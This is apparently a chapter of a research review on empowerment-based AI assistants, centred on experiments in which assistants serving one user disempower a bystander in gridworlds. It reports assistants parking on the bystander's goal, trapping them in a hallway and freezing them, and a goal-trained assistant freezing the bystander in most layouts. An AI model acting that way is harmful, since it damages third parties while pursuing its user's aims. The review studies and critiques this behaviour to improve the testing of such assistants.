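The assistants described so far had one person to help and didn't have to consider anyone else's plans. In a home or a hospital, other people share the space, and an assistant that moves an obstacle out of one person's way can put it in someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner raised this problem in a short conference abstract, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (2025). In November 2025 they published their experiments, which used hand-designed maps, as *When Empowerment Disempowers*. The current version, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, has a fourth author, Claire Jie Zhang, and tests the assistants on randomly generated layouts.

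### A grid with a bystander

The experiments use Disempower-Grid, a set of gridworlds that each contain a user, a bystander and an assistant. In the main experiment, the grid is 5 by 5, with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each have a goal cell. Each time either one reaches their goal, they earn a point and get a new random goal. A run lasts 50 steps.

A path planner called A*, which finds the shortest open route, plays both people. These simulated humans can't move boxes, ask the assistant to stop or learn to keep out of its way. (In the first version, the simulated humans learned by reinforcement learning alongside an assistant that acted at random.)

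The researchers varied what the assistant can do:

- An embodied assistant occupies a cell, walks around and moves boxes next to it. It can push and pull them or, in a more limited version, only push.
- A disembodied assistant takes up no space and can move any box on the grid to a free neighbouring cell.
- A disembodied assistant with a freeze action can also stop the bystander from moving for four steps.

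The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of the four sets of abilities. The generator puts the user in a cell with few exits and places boxes in front of them. It then places the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest route and rejects any layout in which the bystander can't reach their goal. Because the user starts with very little freedom to move and the bystander starts with a clear path, the layouts are a good test of whether helping one person harms another. However, they probably show higher rates of harm than layouts in which the bystander also needed help.

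### How the paper defines disempowerment

The assistant's reward at each step is the user's estimated empowerment. The bystander's empowerment does not affect the reward, but the researchers track it. They add it up over a run, giving later steps slightly less weight, and compare the total with what the bystander gets under a reference assistant:

disempowerment = bystander's total with the reference assistant − bystander's total with the trained assistant

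The reference is an assistant that picks its actions at random. If the difference is above zero, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

According to a theorem in the paper, the bystander must end up worse off if the trained assistant takes trade-off actions often enough for the bystander's losses to outweigh any gains elsewhere. Trade-off actions raise the user's total and lower the bystander's, compared with what the random assistant would achieve from the same position. The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses, and it doesn't predict which maps will cause trouble.

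The condition also seems too weak to guarantee the conclusion. Suppose the assistant has four opening moves. One leads to a good position and the other three leave the bystander with nothing. From the good position, three moves give the bystander a total of 6 bits, and the fourth, which suits the user best, gives 2. The trained assistant goes to the good position and makes the fourth move, so the bystander gets 2 bits.

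The random assistant would average 5 bits from that position, so the loss under the theorem is 3 bits. Weighted by how much more often the trained assistant makes the move, the loss is 2.25 bits. The largest gain elsewhere is 1 bit, so the condition is satisfied. But the theorem's loss is measured from a position that the random assistant seldom reaches. From the start of the run, the random assistant averages only 1.25 bits, so the bystander is better off with the trained assistant.

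### What the estimator measures

The paper's text uses effective empowerment, measured over a person's next few actions taken together. The published algorithm computes something different:

1. Start the simulator in the current state and pick one of the person's actions.
2. Let the person take that action while everyone else acts at random.
3. Let everyone, including the person, act at random until three steps have passed, and record the cell where the person ends up.
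4. Repeat this many times for every possible first action, then calculate how much information the first action carries about the final cell.

Some departure from the definition was unavoidable because predictable people have almost no effective empowerment. A planner with a known goal is almost completely predictable, so no assistant could lower its score much. Using random actions solves this because the score then measures what the bystander could do rather than what they will do.

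But measuring only the first action makes the scores very small. The table compares these scores with full three-step empowerment for a person who can move in four directions or stay put, with nobody else nearby.

| Bystander's situation | Three-step empowerment | Algorithm's score with unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of an empty 5-by-5 grid | 4.39 bits | 0.70 bits |
| Corner of an empty 5-by-5 grid | 3.32 bits | 0.25 bits |
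| Shut in a space of two cells | 1 bit | 0.06 bits |
| Frozen for the next three steps | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The algorithm ranks these situations correctly, and because it accounts for chance, it doesn't mistake an icy floor for freedom as the variance proxy does. It detects boxes close to the bystander, an assistant standing next to them, and freezing. However, a bystander in a corner scores about a third as much as one in the centre, even if nothing blocks either of them. Some of the measured loss could therefore come from where the bystander's goals happened to appear, unless the researchers average over enough runs to remove this effect.

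The algorithm misses anything more than three steps away, such as a box that blocks the far end of a long hallway. The bystander's score falls only when they get close to the box.

More importantly, the trained assistant's future behaviour has no effect on the score. The simulation replaces the trained assistant with a random one, so the trained assistant affects the score only through the positions it creates. If it has stopped on a cell and would stay there, its random replacement will probably wander off within a step or two. If it moves a box in front of the bystander every time they approach a doorway, the bystander still gets a normal score whenever they are out in the open.

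This weakens one of the paper's arguments for its measure. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* argues that older measures of side effects depend only on which states remain accessible, so they miss an assistant that reduces the bystander's influence without making any state inaccessible. The definition would detect such an assistant, but the algorithm mostly wouldn't unless the assistant's behaviour also left the bystander in more restricted positions.

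### How often the bystander lost out

The paper compares the empowerment-based assistant with one it calls goal inference. According to an appendix, however, an assistant trained to help the user reach their goal can see the goal, so it appears to be an oracle that doesn't need to infer anything. The table shows the percentage of layouts in which each assistant disempowered the bystander.

| Assistant's abilities | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's goal |
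|---|---|---|
| Embodied (two versions) | 43% and 56% | 49% and 61% |
| Disembodied, moves any box | 31% | 58% |
| Disembodied, can also freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The abstract of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* gives the range as 27–96%, but the top of that range comes from the assistant that knew the goal. The range for the empowerment-based assistant is 27–56%.

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as disempowerment. The definition sets no minimum drop in empowerment, so a drop of a thousandth of a bit counts as much as locking the bystander in. The first version also had no minimum. It counted a layout if the user's average empowerment rose and the bystander's fell between the first five and last five rounds of training.

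If an assistant had no effect on the bystander, chance differences between runs would still produce a drop in about half the layouts. With 100 layouts, any result from about 40% to 60% would be unsurprising. Four of the eight rates fall within that range, and the 61% is just outside it. The assistants in those tests may still have done harm, because the percentages alone can't distinguish chance differences from serious harm in half the layouts and large benefits in the other half. The average size of the drop, or the number of layouts in which the bystander lost at least a tenth of their empowerment, would be much more informative.

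Disembodied assistants trained on the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 31% and 27% of layouts, so the bystander did at least as well as with a random assistant in about seven layouts out of ten. These rates are too far from 50% to be noise. The goal-trained assistant's rate of 96% is also well beyond chance and is the strongest evidence of harm in the table.

The choice of objective clearly matters only for the disembodied assistants. A chi-square test on these totals gives p-values of about 0.4 and 0.5 for the two embodied versions, so there is no good evidence that either objective is worse. For the disembodied assistants, the differences (31% against 58%, and 27% against 96%) are far too large to be due to chance.

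This comparison provides little evidence about how goal inference would work in practice. An assistant that already knows the goal can't harm the bystander by guessing wrong, so its high rates must come from pursuing the user's goal with no concern for anyone else. A real goal-inference assistant would be unsure of the goal for part of each run, which might make it more cautious or lead it to move more boxes.

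### Four kinds of harm

The researchers identify four ways in which assistants disempowered the bystander. In one, an embodied assistant parks on the bystander's goal, much as a block ended up on the user's goal in Du and colleagues' gridworld. The planner moves the bystander next to the occupied cell, where it waits. The assistant has no reason to leave unless it is restricting the user, so the bystander may earn no more points for the rest of the run. The estimator would show only a modest drop in the bystander's empowerment, because it treats the parked assistant as an obstacle that is about to move.

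An assistant can also create a bottleneck. The clearest example comes from the first version, on a map with a hallway wide enough for one person. The assistant pushed a box to one side to help the user, trapping the bystander in the hallway. The user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside. The assistant could have pulled the box back but never did, because reopening the hallway would not have increased its reward.

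Limiting the assistant's abilities didn't stop it from disempowering the bystander. In the first version, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less than one that could do both, but it disempowered the bystander about as much. An assistant that can't pull also can't undo some of its mistakes, such as pushing a box against a wall.

The third kind of harm is leaving a trapped bystander shut in. Unlike closing the hallway, this can happen when the assistant did nothing to trap the person. It counts as disempowerment only because the assistant is compared with a random one, which sometimes frees the bystander by accident. An assistant that ignores the bystander therefore scores worse, even though the bystander would be just as stuck with no assistant at all.

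The last is freezing, which takes away all of the bystander's control at once. A frozen person's next action has no effect, so the estimator gives a score of zero until the freeze ends.

### Why the empowerment-based assistant seldom gained from freezing

When the freeze action was available, the assistant trained on the user's goal disempowered the bystander in almost every layout, while the one trained on the user's empowerment did so at its lowest rate. Much of the difference probably comes from how the bystander's movements affect each reward.

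The goal-trained assistant is rewarded for what actually happens. On a 5-by-5 grid with walls and boxes, a bystander heading to their own goal will often get in the user's way. Freezing the bystander at the right moment keeps the user's route clear and carries no penalty for the assistant.

The empowerment-based assistant gets its reward from simulated futures in which the bystander moves at random. Suppose the bystander is next to a cell that the user needs and is certain to enter it on the next step. If they have five possible actions, they enter it on that step in only one in five simulations, and they may then leave again. The simulated futures therefore include little of the interference that freezing the bystander would prevent, so freezing them raises the reward only slightly. If the bystander is already in the way, freezing them can lower the reward, because in the simulation they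 would otherwise soon move away.

The assistant's restraint is a side effect of how empowerment is estimated, not a result of aiming for empowerment. If the estimator accurately predicted the real bystander's behavior instead of assuming random actions, the estimate would be closer to the paper's definition, but the assistant would probably have a stronger reason to freeze people. In the first version, on one hand-designed map, an assistant trained only on the user's empowerment did learn to freeze the bystander, and it did so more often as training went on. As freezing increased, the user's empowerment rose and the bystander's fell.

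Using a random assistant as the reference may also have lowered the 27% figure, because a random assistant freezes people too. If freezing is one of ten equally likely actions and lasts four steps, the random assistant keeps the bystander frozen about a third of the time. A trained assistant that never froze anyone would then raise the bystander's average score by roughly half, other things being equal, so it could block a doorway and still not count as disempowering. The exact share of time the bystander is frozen depends on how many boxes the assistant can move, but a random assistant is clearly a poor standard of harmless behaviour in this setting.

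### A random assistant as the standard

Research on side effects more often compares an agent with one that does nothing. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes two common versions of this comparison, one in which the agent has been inactive from the start and one in which it does nothing only on the latest step. An inactive assistant would be a more natural reference for a bystander who never asked for help, since it shows how they would have managed if the assistant had never been switched on.

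Replacing the random assistant as the reference would change the results in both directions. An assistant that leaves a trapped bystander alone would no longer count as harmful, but one that occasionally freezes the bystander or leaves a few boxes in their way would look worse, because the random assistant does these things too.

Doing nothing isn't always a safe standard either. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) warns that a poor choice of reference can create bad incentives, and that an agent compared with inaction isn't penalized for side effects that would also have occurred if it had done nothing. An embodied assistant that stands still in a narrow hallway blocks it, so "no action" would have to mean a grid without the assistant. The most useful report would give the bystander's results with no assistant, an inactive one, a random one and the trained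 one, so that readers could distinguish harm from a failure to help.

Counting the goals a planner reaches would also measure practical harm better than estimating its empowerment. A planner that needs only one route can lose several side exits, which lowers its empowerment, and still reach as many goals. It can also lose every remaining point in a run because of one occupied cell that barely affects its empowerment.

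### Rewarding the assistant for both people

An obvious remedy is to include the bystander in the assistant's reward. The researchers tried adding the two people's empowerment together with equal weight:

reward = user's empowerment + bystander's empowerment

The experiment used 110 variations of the hallway map and an assistant that could push and pull boxes. The walls, boxes and starting positions stayed the same, while the positions of the goal and a key needed to enter it changed. An assistant trained only on the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of the 110 variations. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, which prevented the assistant from pushing the box across it.

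The 106 cases all share the same bottleneck, so they are not independent evidence. The 96% rate is also far above the 43% and 56% for embodied assistants on random layouts. According to the first version, its maps were designed by hand because disempowerment needs a bottleneck, and the user started in a corner to make the contrast as strong as possible.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* reports that the joint reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the other 48%. However, an appendix to the first version reports an increase in 51 layouts (48%) and no increase in 55 (52%), so the two percentages may be swapped. Either way, the bystander gained empowerment in about half the layouts.

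The gains were small. In the layouts where the bystander's empowerment rose, it was on average 2.08% higher than with a random assistant. In the others it was 0.59% lower, which could be chance (p = 0.10). So the joint reward mostly returned the bystander to about the same level as with a random assistant. That was still better than shutting them in the hallway, and it surprised the researchers, who had expected the joint reward to fail.

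Across the 106 layouts, the user earned significantly less reward with the joint objective than with the assistant that served only the user, while the bystander earned significantly more (p < 0.001 for both). The paper plots these rewards but gives only the significance tests in its text, so it is hard to judge whether the bystander gained more than the user lost. On the original hallway map, both people still did better with the joint objective than with a random assistant. The earlier conference abstract by Yang and colleagues had described extensions that empower one person without harming another. The joint objective comes fairly close to that, but it makes the assistant less useful to the user.

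Whether this is a fault depends on what the user is entitled to. If the user's extra points came from trapping someone else, losing them seems fair. If the assistant left a path blocked because clearing it would have inconvenienced the bystander for two steps, many people would want it to clear the path anyway. The joint reward does not distinguish between these cases. The first version adds that the joint reward would be harder to use with several bystanders, because the assistant would need to know what actions each of them can take.

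An equal-weight sum doesn't rule out sacrificing the bystander either. If both people have 2 bits, the assistant can improve the total from 4 to 5 by giving the user 5 bits and leaving the bystander with none. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proposes a different way to combine people's power, using a measure based on the goals each person could attain:

combined power = −log₂ of the sum over people of 2^(−ξ × that person's power)

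The parameter ξ (xi) controls how strongly the formula penalizes inequality. With ξ at 1, two people with 2 bits each have a combined power of 1, while 5 bits for one and none for the other gives −0.04. If one of two people has no power, their combined power can't rise above 0, however much the other has. An assistant would therefore always score higher by giving both slightly more than 1 bit than by leaving one with none.

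This formula would give an assistant a strong reason to leave the hallway open, but it could leave the user even worse off than the equal-weight sum did. The paper proposing it is theoretical and leaves experiments to a companion paper.

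## How realistic the tests were and what a stronger test needs

A program played the user in most tests of empowerment-based assistants, as in Yang and colleagues' bystander experiments. The table compares the main tests but leaves out the game companion and the two helpers discussed with it, because none of them had a confirmed human user.

| Test | User | World and actions | What the assistant observed | Could the user adapt? | Time together | Compared with | Cost of failure |
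|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, blocks | Greedy walker (program) | Grid with 2 or 4 movable blocks | Positions of user and blocks | No | Up to 1,000 steps per trial | Goal inference, oracle | Failed trial |
| Du and colleagues, lander | 20 people | One craft, 6 actions | Craft's state, user's last 20 inputs | Yes | 50 episodes per copilot, about 17 minutes at most | Same copilot without the bonus | Crash in a game |
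| Myers and colleagues, blocks | Program | 5-by-5 grid, 2 to 10 blocks | Full state, user's actions | No separate results | Up to about 1.5 million training steps | AvE, goal inference, reward inference, random | Lower reward |
| Myers and colleagues, cooking | Clone of recorded players | 3 small kitchens, 6 actions | Full state, user's actions | No | 5 to 10 hours of computing per training run | AvE, reward inference, random | Fewer soups |
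| Yang and colleagues, bystander | Path planner | 5-by-5 grid with walls and boxes | Full state except the goals | No | 1.25 million training steps, in runs of 50 | Goal-trained assistant, random | Fewer points |
| Reddy and colleagues, mouse | 12 people | One cursor, one angle to learn | Mouse signals, cursor's state | Yes | Under 30 minutes | Random angles | Missed target |
| Ellis and colleagues, code | 18 people | Python editor, free typing | Program text | Yes | Up to 15 minutes per assistant | Untrained assistant | Failed program |

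Only three of these seven tests involved people, 50 in total, and nobody spent more than about half an hour with any one system. In all three, people shared controls, an interface or a text with the assistant. In the tests where the user and assistant acted separately in a shared workspace, a program played the user, so the evidence on assistants that stand in doorways or push boxes onto goals comes entirely from simulations.

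Failure had almost no consequences for the participants, so they could let a strange copilot override them and see what happened. Someone in a powered wheelchair would probably fight the controls or switch the system off. Du and colleagues suggest elder care, prosthetics, drones and robot arms as possible applications, but call for safety procedures and strict certification first because failures could seriously harm people. A 33% landing rate may be an improvement in a game, but it would be too low for any of those uses.

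Most of the assistants also received the user's actions as key presses, mouse movements or typed text. A helper in a real kitchen would have to recognize actions through a camera and would sometimes misidentify them. Suppose a person chooses equally often between two actions that always work, and the software mislabels one action in ten. The labels then carry 0.53 bits about the result instead of 1 bit, the same as in the slippery corridor. An assistant that relies on the labels can't tell whether the person's actions are failing or the software is mislabeling them. It could raise its reward by keeping the person wherever the camera has the clearest view.

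### Tasks that suited the objective

The NeurIPS reviewer objected that in both of Du and colleagues' tasks, more reachable states meant a better chance of reaching the goal. The block world is the clearest example. If the goal is equally likely to be in any of 25 cells, someone who can reach k cells has a k/25 chance of being able to reach the goal. When nothing is random, that person has log₂ k bits of empowerment. Going from 5 reachable cells to 10 raises the chance from 20% to 40% and empowerment from 2.32 to 3.32 bits. An assistant that increases one also increases the other, so a task like this can't show what happens when they conflict.

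In the lander game, the reviewer's point holds for most of a flight but not at touchdown, because a pilot can steer a stable craft to more landing sites than an unstable one while it is still in the air.

People's goals are rarely spread so evenly. Someone may go to the fridge ten times a day and never to the corner behind the sofa. An assistant that counts reachable cells would still score higher by clearing ten cells behind the sofa than by clearing the one in front of the fridge. The theorem behind ESR has the same limitation.

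The starting positions also helped the assistants. The starts that Du and colleagues highlighted and the layouts that Yang and colleagues used all trapped the user, and almost any new option is useful to someone who can't move. The tests show much less about users who can already move freely, which describes most people most of the time.

The NeurIPS reviewer also asked for environments with hazards. On a grid without hazards, reaching an extra cell is harmless. In a house, opening the safety gate at the top of the stairs lets a toddler reach many more places, and an assistant trained only on empowerment would earn a reward for opening it.

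According to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, classic empowerment leaves out people's limited rationality, whether they reach their goals, and how to weigh several people's interests. A test can expose all three omissions only if its users make mistakes, it measures success separately from empowerment, and it includes more than one person. None of the seven tests meets all three conditions. Yang and colleagues included a second person and counted goals reached, but their users were path planners that always took the shortest open route.

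The cooking and coding studies gave the empowerment objective less of an advantage because success meant finishing a product rather than reaching a place. But every cook wanted to serve onion soup, and every programmer had a set of tests to pass. Neither study included a user who wanted something unusual.

### From simulated partners to people

Research on the game Overcooked provides the best evidence on whether results with simulated partners carry over to people. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced the research version of the game in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, split the recordings into two sets, and trained a model to imitate the players in each set. Assistants trained with one model as a partner and were tested with the other, which stood in for a new person.

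Agents trained only with copies of themselves scored very well together and much worse with the test clone. An agent trained with the first clone did better, but still scored lower than one trained directly with the test clone. Carroll and colleagues call that last result the "gold standard" because no real assistant could practise with an exact copy of its user.

ESR appears to have had this advantage in the cooking game, so it may score lower with a different clone, and lower still with a person.

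When Carroll and colleagues repeated the comparison with real people, the agent trained with a clone again did better in most kitchens, but the pattern was weaker. They report that their clone predicted real people much less accurately than it predicted the test clone. Training with a rough model of people still helped, but testing with the same kind of model in place of a real user can exaggerate the benefit.

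Small details of a clone can also affect how harmful an assistant looks. Carroll and colleagues' clones sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so they added a rule that makes a stuck clone take a random action. A simulated user with this rule will eventually get around a helper that blocks its way, but one without it may stay stuck until the episode ends. A paper that reports blocking should state whether its simulated user has such a rule.

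More recent comparisons suggest that simulated partners can also hide differences between assistants. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* reports that its new agent tied for the best score when paired with a simulated human, but beat other published work by more than 23% when paired with real people. The agent's lead over HiPT grew from 17% with a simulated human to 26% with people. Its lead over GAMMA was 25% with a simulated human and about 21% with people in the one kitchen where the paper could compare them. The exact percentages are uncertain because they combine results from different teams and participants, but they give little reason to expect a ranking from simulations to hold for people.

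People also learn different habits from artificial partners, and a more sophisticated program isn't necessarily a better substitute for a person. In *Asynchronous Training of Mixed-Role Human Actors in a Partially-Observable Environment* (2024), 52 volunteers played waiters and trained with a chef. Those who trained with a human chef later did better than those who trained with a program. The gap was about three times as large when the program was a learned "apprentice" chef as when it followed simple rules (0.42 against 0.13 on the study's scale).

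An empowerment-based assistant trained with a program may not suit a person, and a person who spends time with it may start to behave differently. Another NeurIPS reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper warned that an overly aggressive assistant could change how people act. A pilot whose commands keep failing might press harder, press less or stop trying to steer. The published landing rates can't show which reaction pilots had.

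Studies with real people have become better controlled. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), 40 participants each played one round of Overcooked with each of six agents, in random order. The software drew each agent at random from five training runs, so one unusually good run couldn't determine the result. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) describes an interface that hides which method is playing and logs every collision.

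These designs are good for comparing partners on first contact but leave little time for adaptation, because a participant who meets six agents in six rounds never plays with the same one twice. *CooT* has a similar format, with seven games and seven different agents in each of three kitchens.

### Why simple tests are still useful

Gridworlds let researchers change one thing at a time. Yang and colleagues designed theirs to vary the assistant's abilities, the layout and the objective independently, without modelling any particular home or workplace. They kept the layouts fixed and changed only the objective, which showed that the objective affected how often the bystander lost out. In a real hospital, the building, staff and patients would all differ between trials.

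Simple tests are also quick to repeat. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant for one layout in about three minutes on a single graphics card. Training a separate assistant for each of their 400 layouts under each of the two objectives would take about 40 hours. Myers and colleagues needed five to ten hours for each training run, and tests with human participants cost far more.

Failures are also easier to explain in a small world. A replay of a gridworld run can show that the assistant has stopped on the bystander's goal, but the published cooking results don't show why AvE did so badly. On a small grid, researchers can also check an empowerment estimate against the exact value.

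Simple tests are more informative when an assistant fails than when it succeeds. If an assistant traps a planner on a 5-by-5 grid, its objective allows that behaviour, even if a real person would sometimes object or climb over the box. An assistant that frees the planner may have succeeded only because every new option in that task was useful. It therefore makes sense to use gridworlds to find problems and discard weak methods before testing with people.

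### A procedure for a stronger test

A cooking game would suit a stronger test because it has a shared workspace, a clear score and existing software for human participants. With small changes, the same procedure would work for a lander or a code editor.

1. Include goals that require giving up options. Some participants could have to use the last ingredient, lock a door behind them or end the round early. Others should have goals that leave their options open. Assign the goals in advance and report success for each group separately, so that help with one kind of goal can't hide obstruction of the other.

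2. Give some participants unusual preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who wants to cook only tomato soup. The trained partner ignores this and adds onions, which makes the soup worthless. A partner with no list of goals ought to handle such a player well, so this is a fair chance for an empowerment-based assistant to show its advantage.

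3. Count interference as well as success. With shared controls, record how often the assistant changes the user's command. In a shared workspace, record how often the user tries to enter a cell that the assistant, or something it moved, is blocking. Also count work that the user has to undo, as Ellis and colleagues did when they logged deleted characters.

4. Run the same tasks with no assistant, a random assistant, an assistant trained only on the task, a current goal-inference method and an oracle. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) shows that the first of these is practical in Overcooked. It compares its 25 participants' scores in one kitchen with the average for a person playing alone and for a person paired with an expert human.

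5. Vary the weight on empowerment and publish every result. Du and colleagues gave landing rates only for their best copilots and tested one weight with people. A study should include at least one weight well above the chosen value, to show how soon the assistant starts to obstruct the user. The researchers should choose the main weight with different users from those in the final test.

6. Train each method several times and assign participants to the resulting assistants at random. Otherwise the study may compare one lucky training run with one unlucky one, however many people take part.

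7. Add a bystander with goals of their own, played by another participant. Compare how many goals the bystander reaches with and without the assistant present.

8. Bring the same people back for several sessions, and remove the assistant in the last one. This would show whether users learn to work with it, come to depend on it or give up resisting it.

The interference counts don't separate harmful overrides from useful ones, such as those that save the user from a crash. To tell them apart, researchers could take a random sample of overrides, restart the simulator from the moment of each one and carry out the user's original command to see what would have happened. They could check blocked moves in the same way, by removing the assistant from the kitchen and letting a simulated user continue.

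The test could also check whether an assistant that supposedly doesn't infer goals has learned to predict the user anyway. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) has its trained agent predict the next state of the game, then uses the positions in that state to work out the partner's predicted move. A similar check on ESR would help explain behaviour such as following the user to an empty pot.

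### How many people the test needs

Suppose a new copilot might raise the landing rate from 33%, the rate with Du and colleagues' empowerment copilot, to 43%. Researchers commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. If every participant tries both copilots, the approximate number of people is

people = 7.84 × (V ÷ m + B) ÷ 10² + 2

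The 7.84 comes from the two chosen percentages, the 10 is the improvement in percentage points, and the final 2 is a small-sample correction. The number of attempts with each copilot is m. V measures the luck in a single attempt with each:

V = 33 × 67 + 43 × 57 = 4,662

B measures how much people differ in the benefit they get. In the lander study, the variances of the two sets of landing rates add up to 9² + 7² = 130, and luck would account for about 72 of that. If each person's two scores were unrelated, the remaining 58 would correspond to a standard deviation in benefit of nearly 8 points. Rounding to 8 gives B = 8² = 64.

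| Attempts with each copilot | People needed |
|---|---|
| 50 | 15 |
| 5 | 81 |
| 1 | 373 |

Du and colleagues' 20 participants were probably enough to detect a 10-point rise, because each person flew 50 short episodes with each copilot. Few other tasks allow so much repetition. If one attempt at a cooking task takes five minutes, 50 attempts would take more than four hours per assistant. Five attempts per assistant are more realistic, but the study would then need about 81 people.

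Testing the empowerment-based assistant against all five alternatives in step 4 would require still more participants. To keep the total risk of a false alarm below 5%, each comparison could carry only a 1% risk. With similar success rates, the study would need about 120 people playing for two and a half hours each, or 300 hours in total, not counting repeat sessions or human bystanders.

Researchers could reduce the number of people and hours needed by first using simulations to narrow the range of weights and find the strongest rival assistant. They could then test people under four conditions: the empowerment-based assistant, that rival, a random assistant and no assistant. This would take about 108 people and 180 hours. Repeat sessions would add hours, but a smaller group could do them, since they are mainly meant to show how people's behaviour changes.
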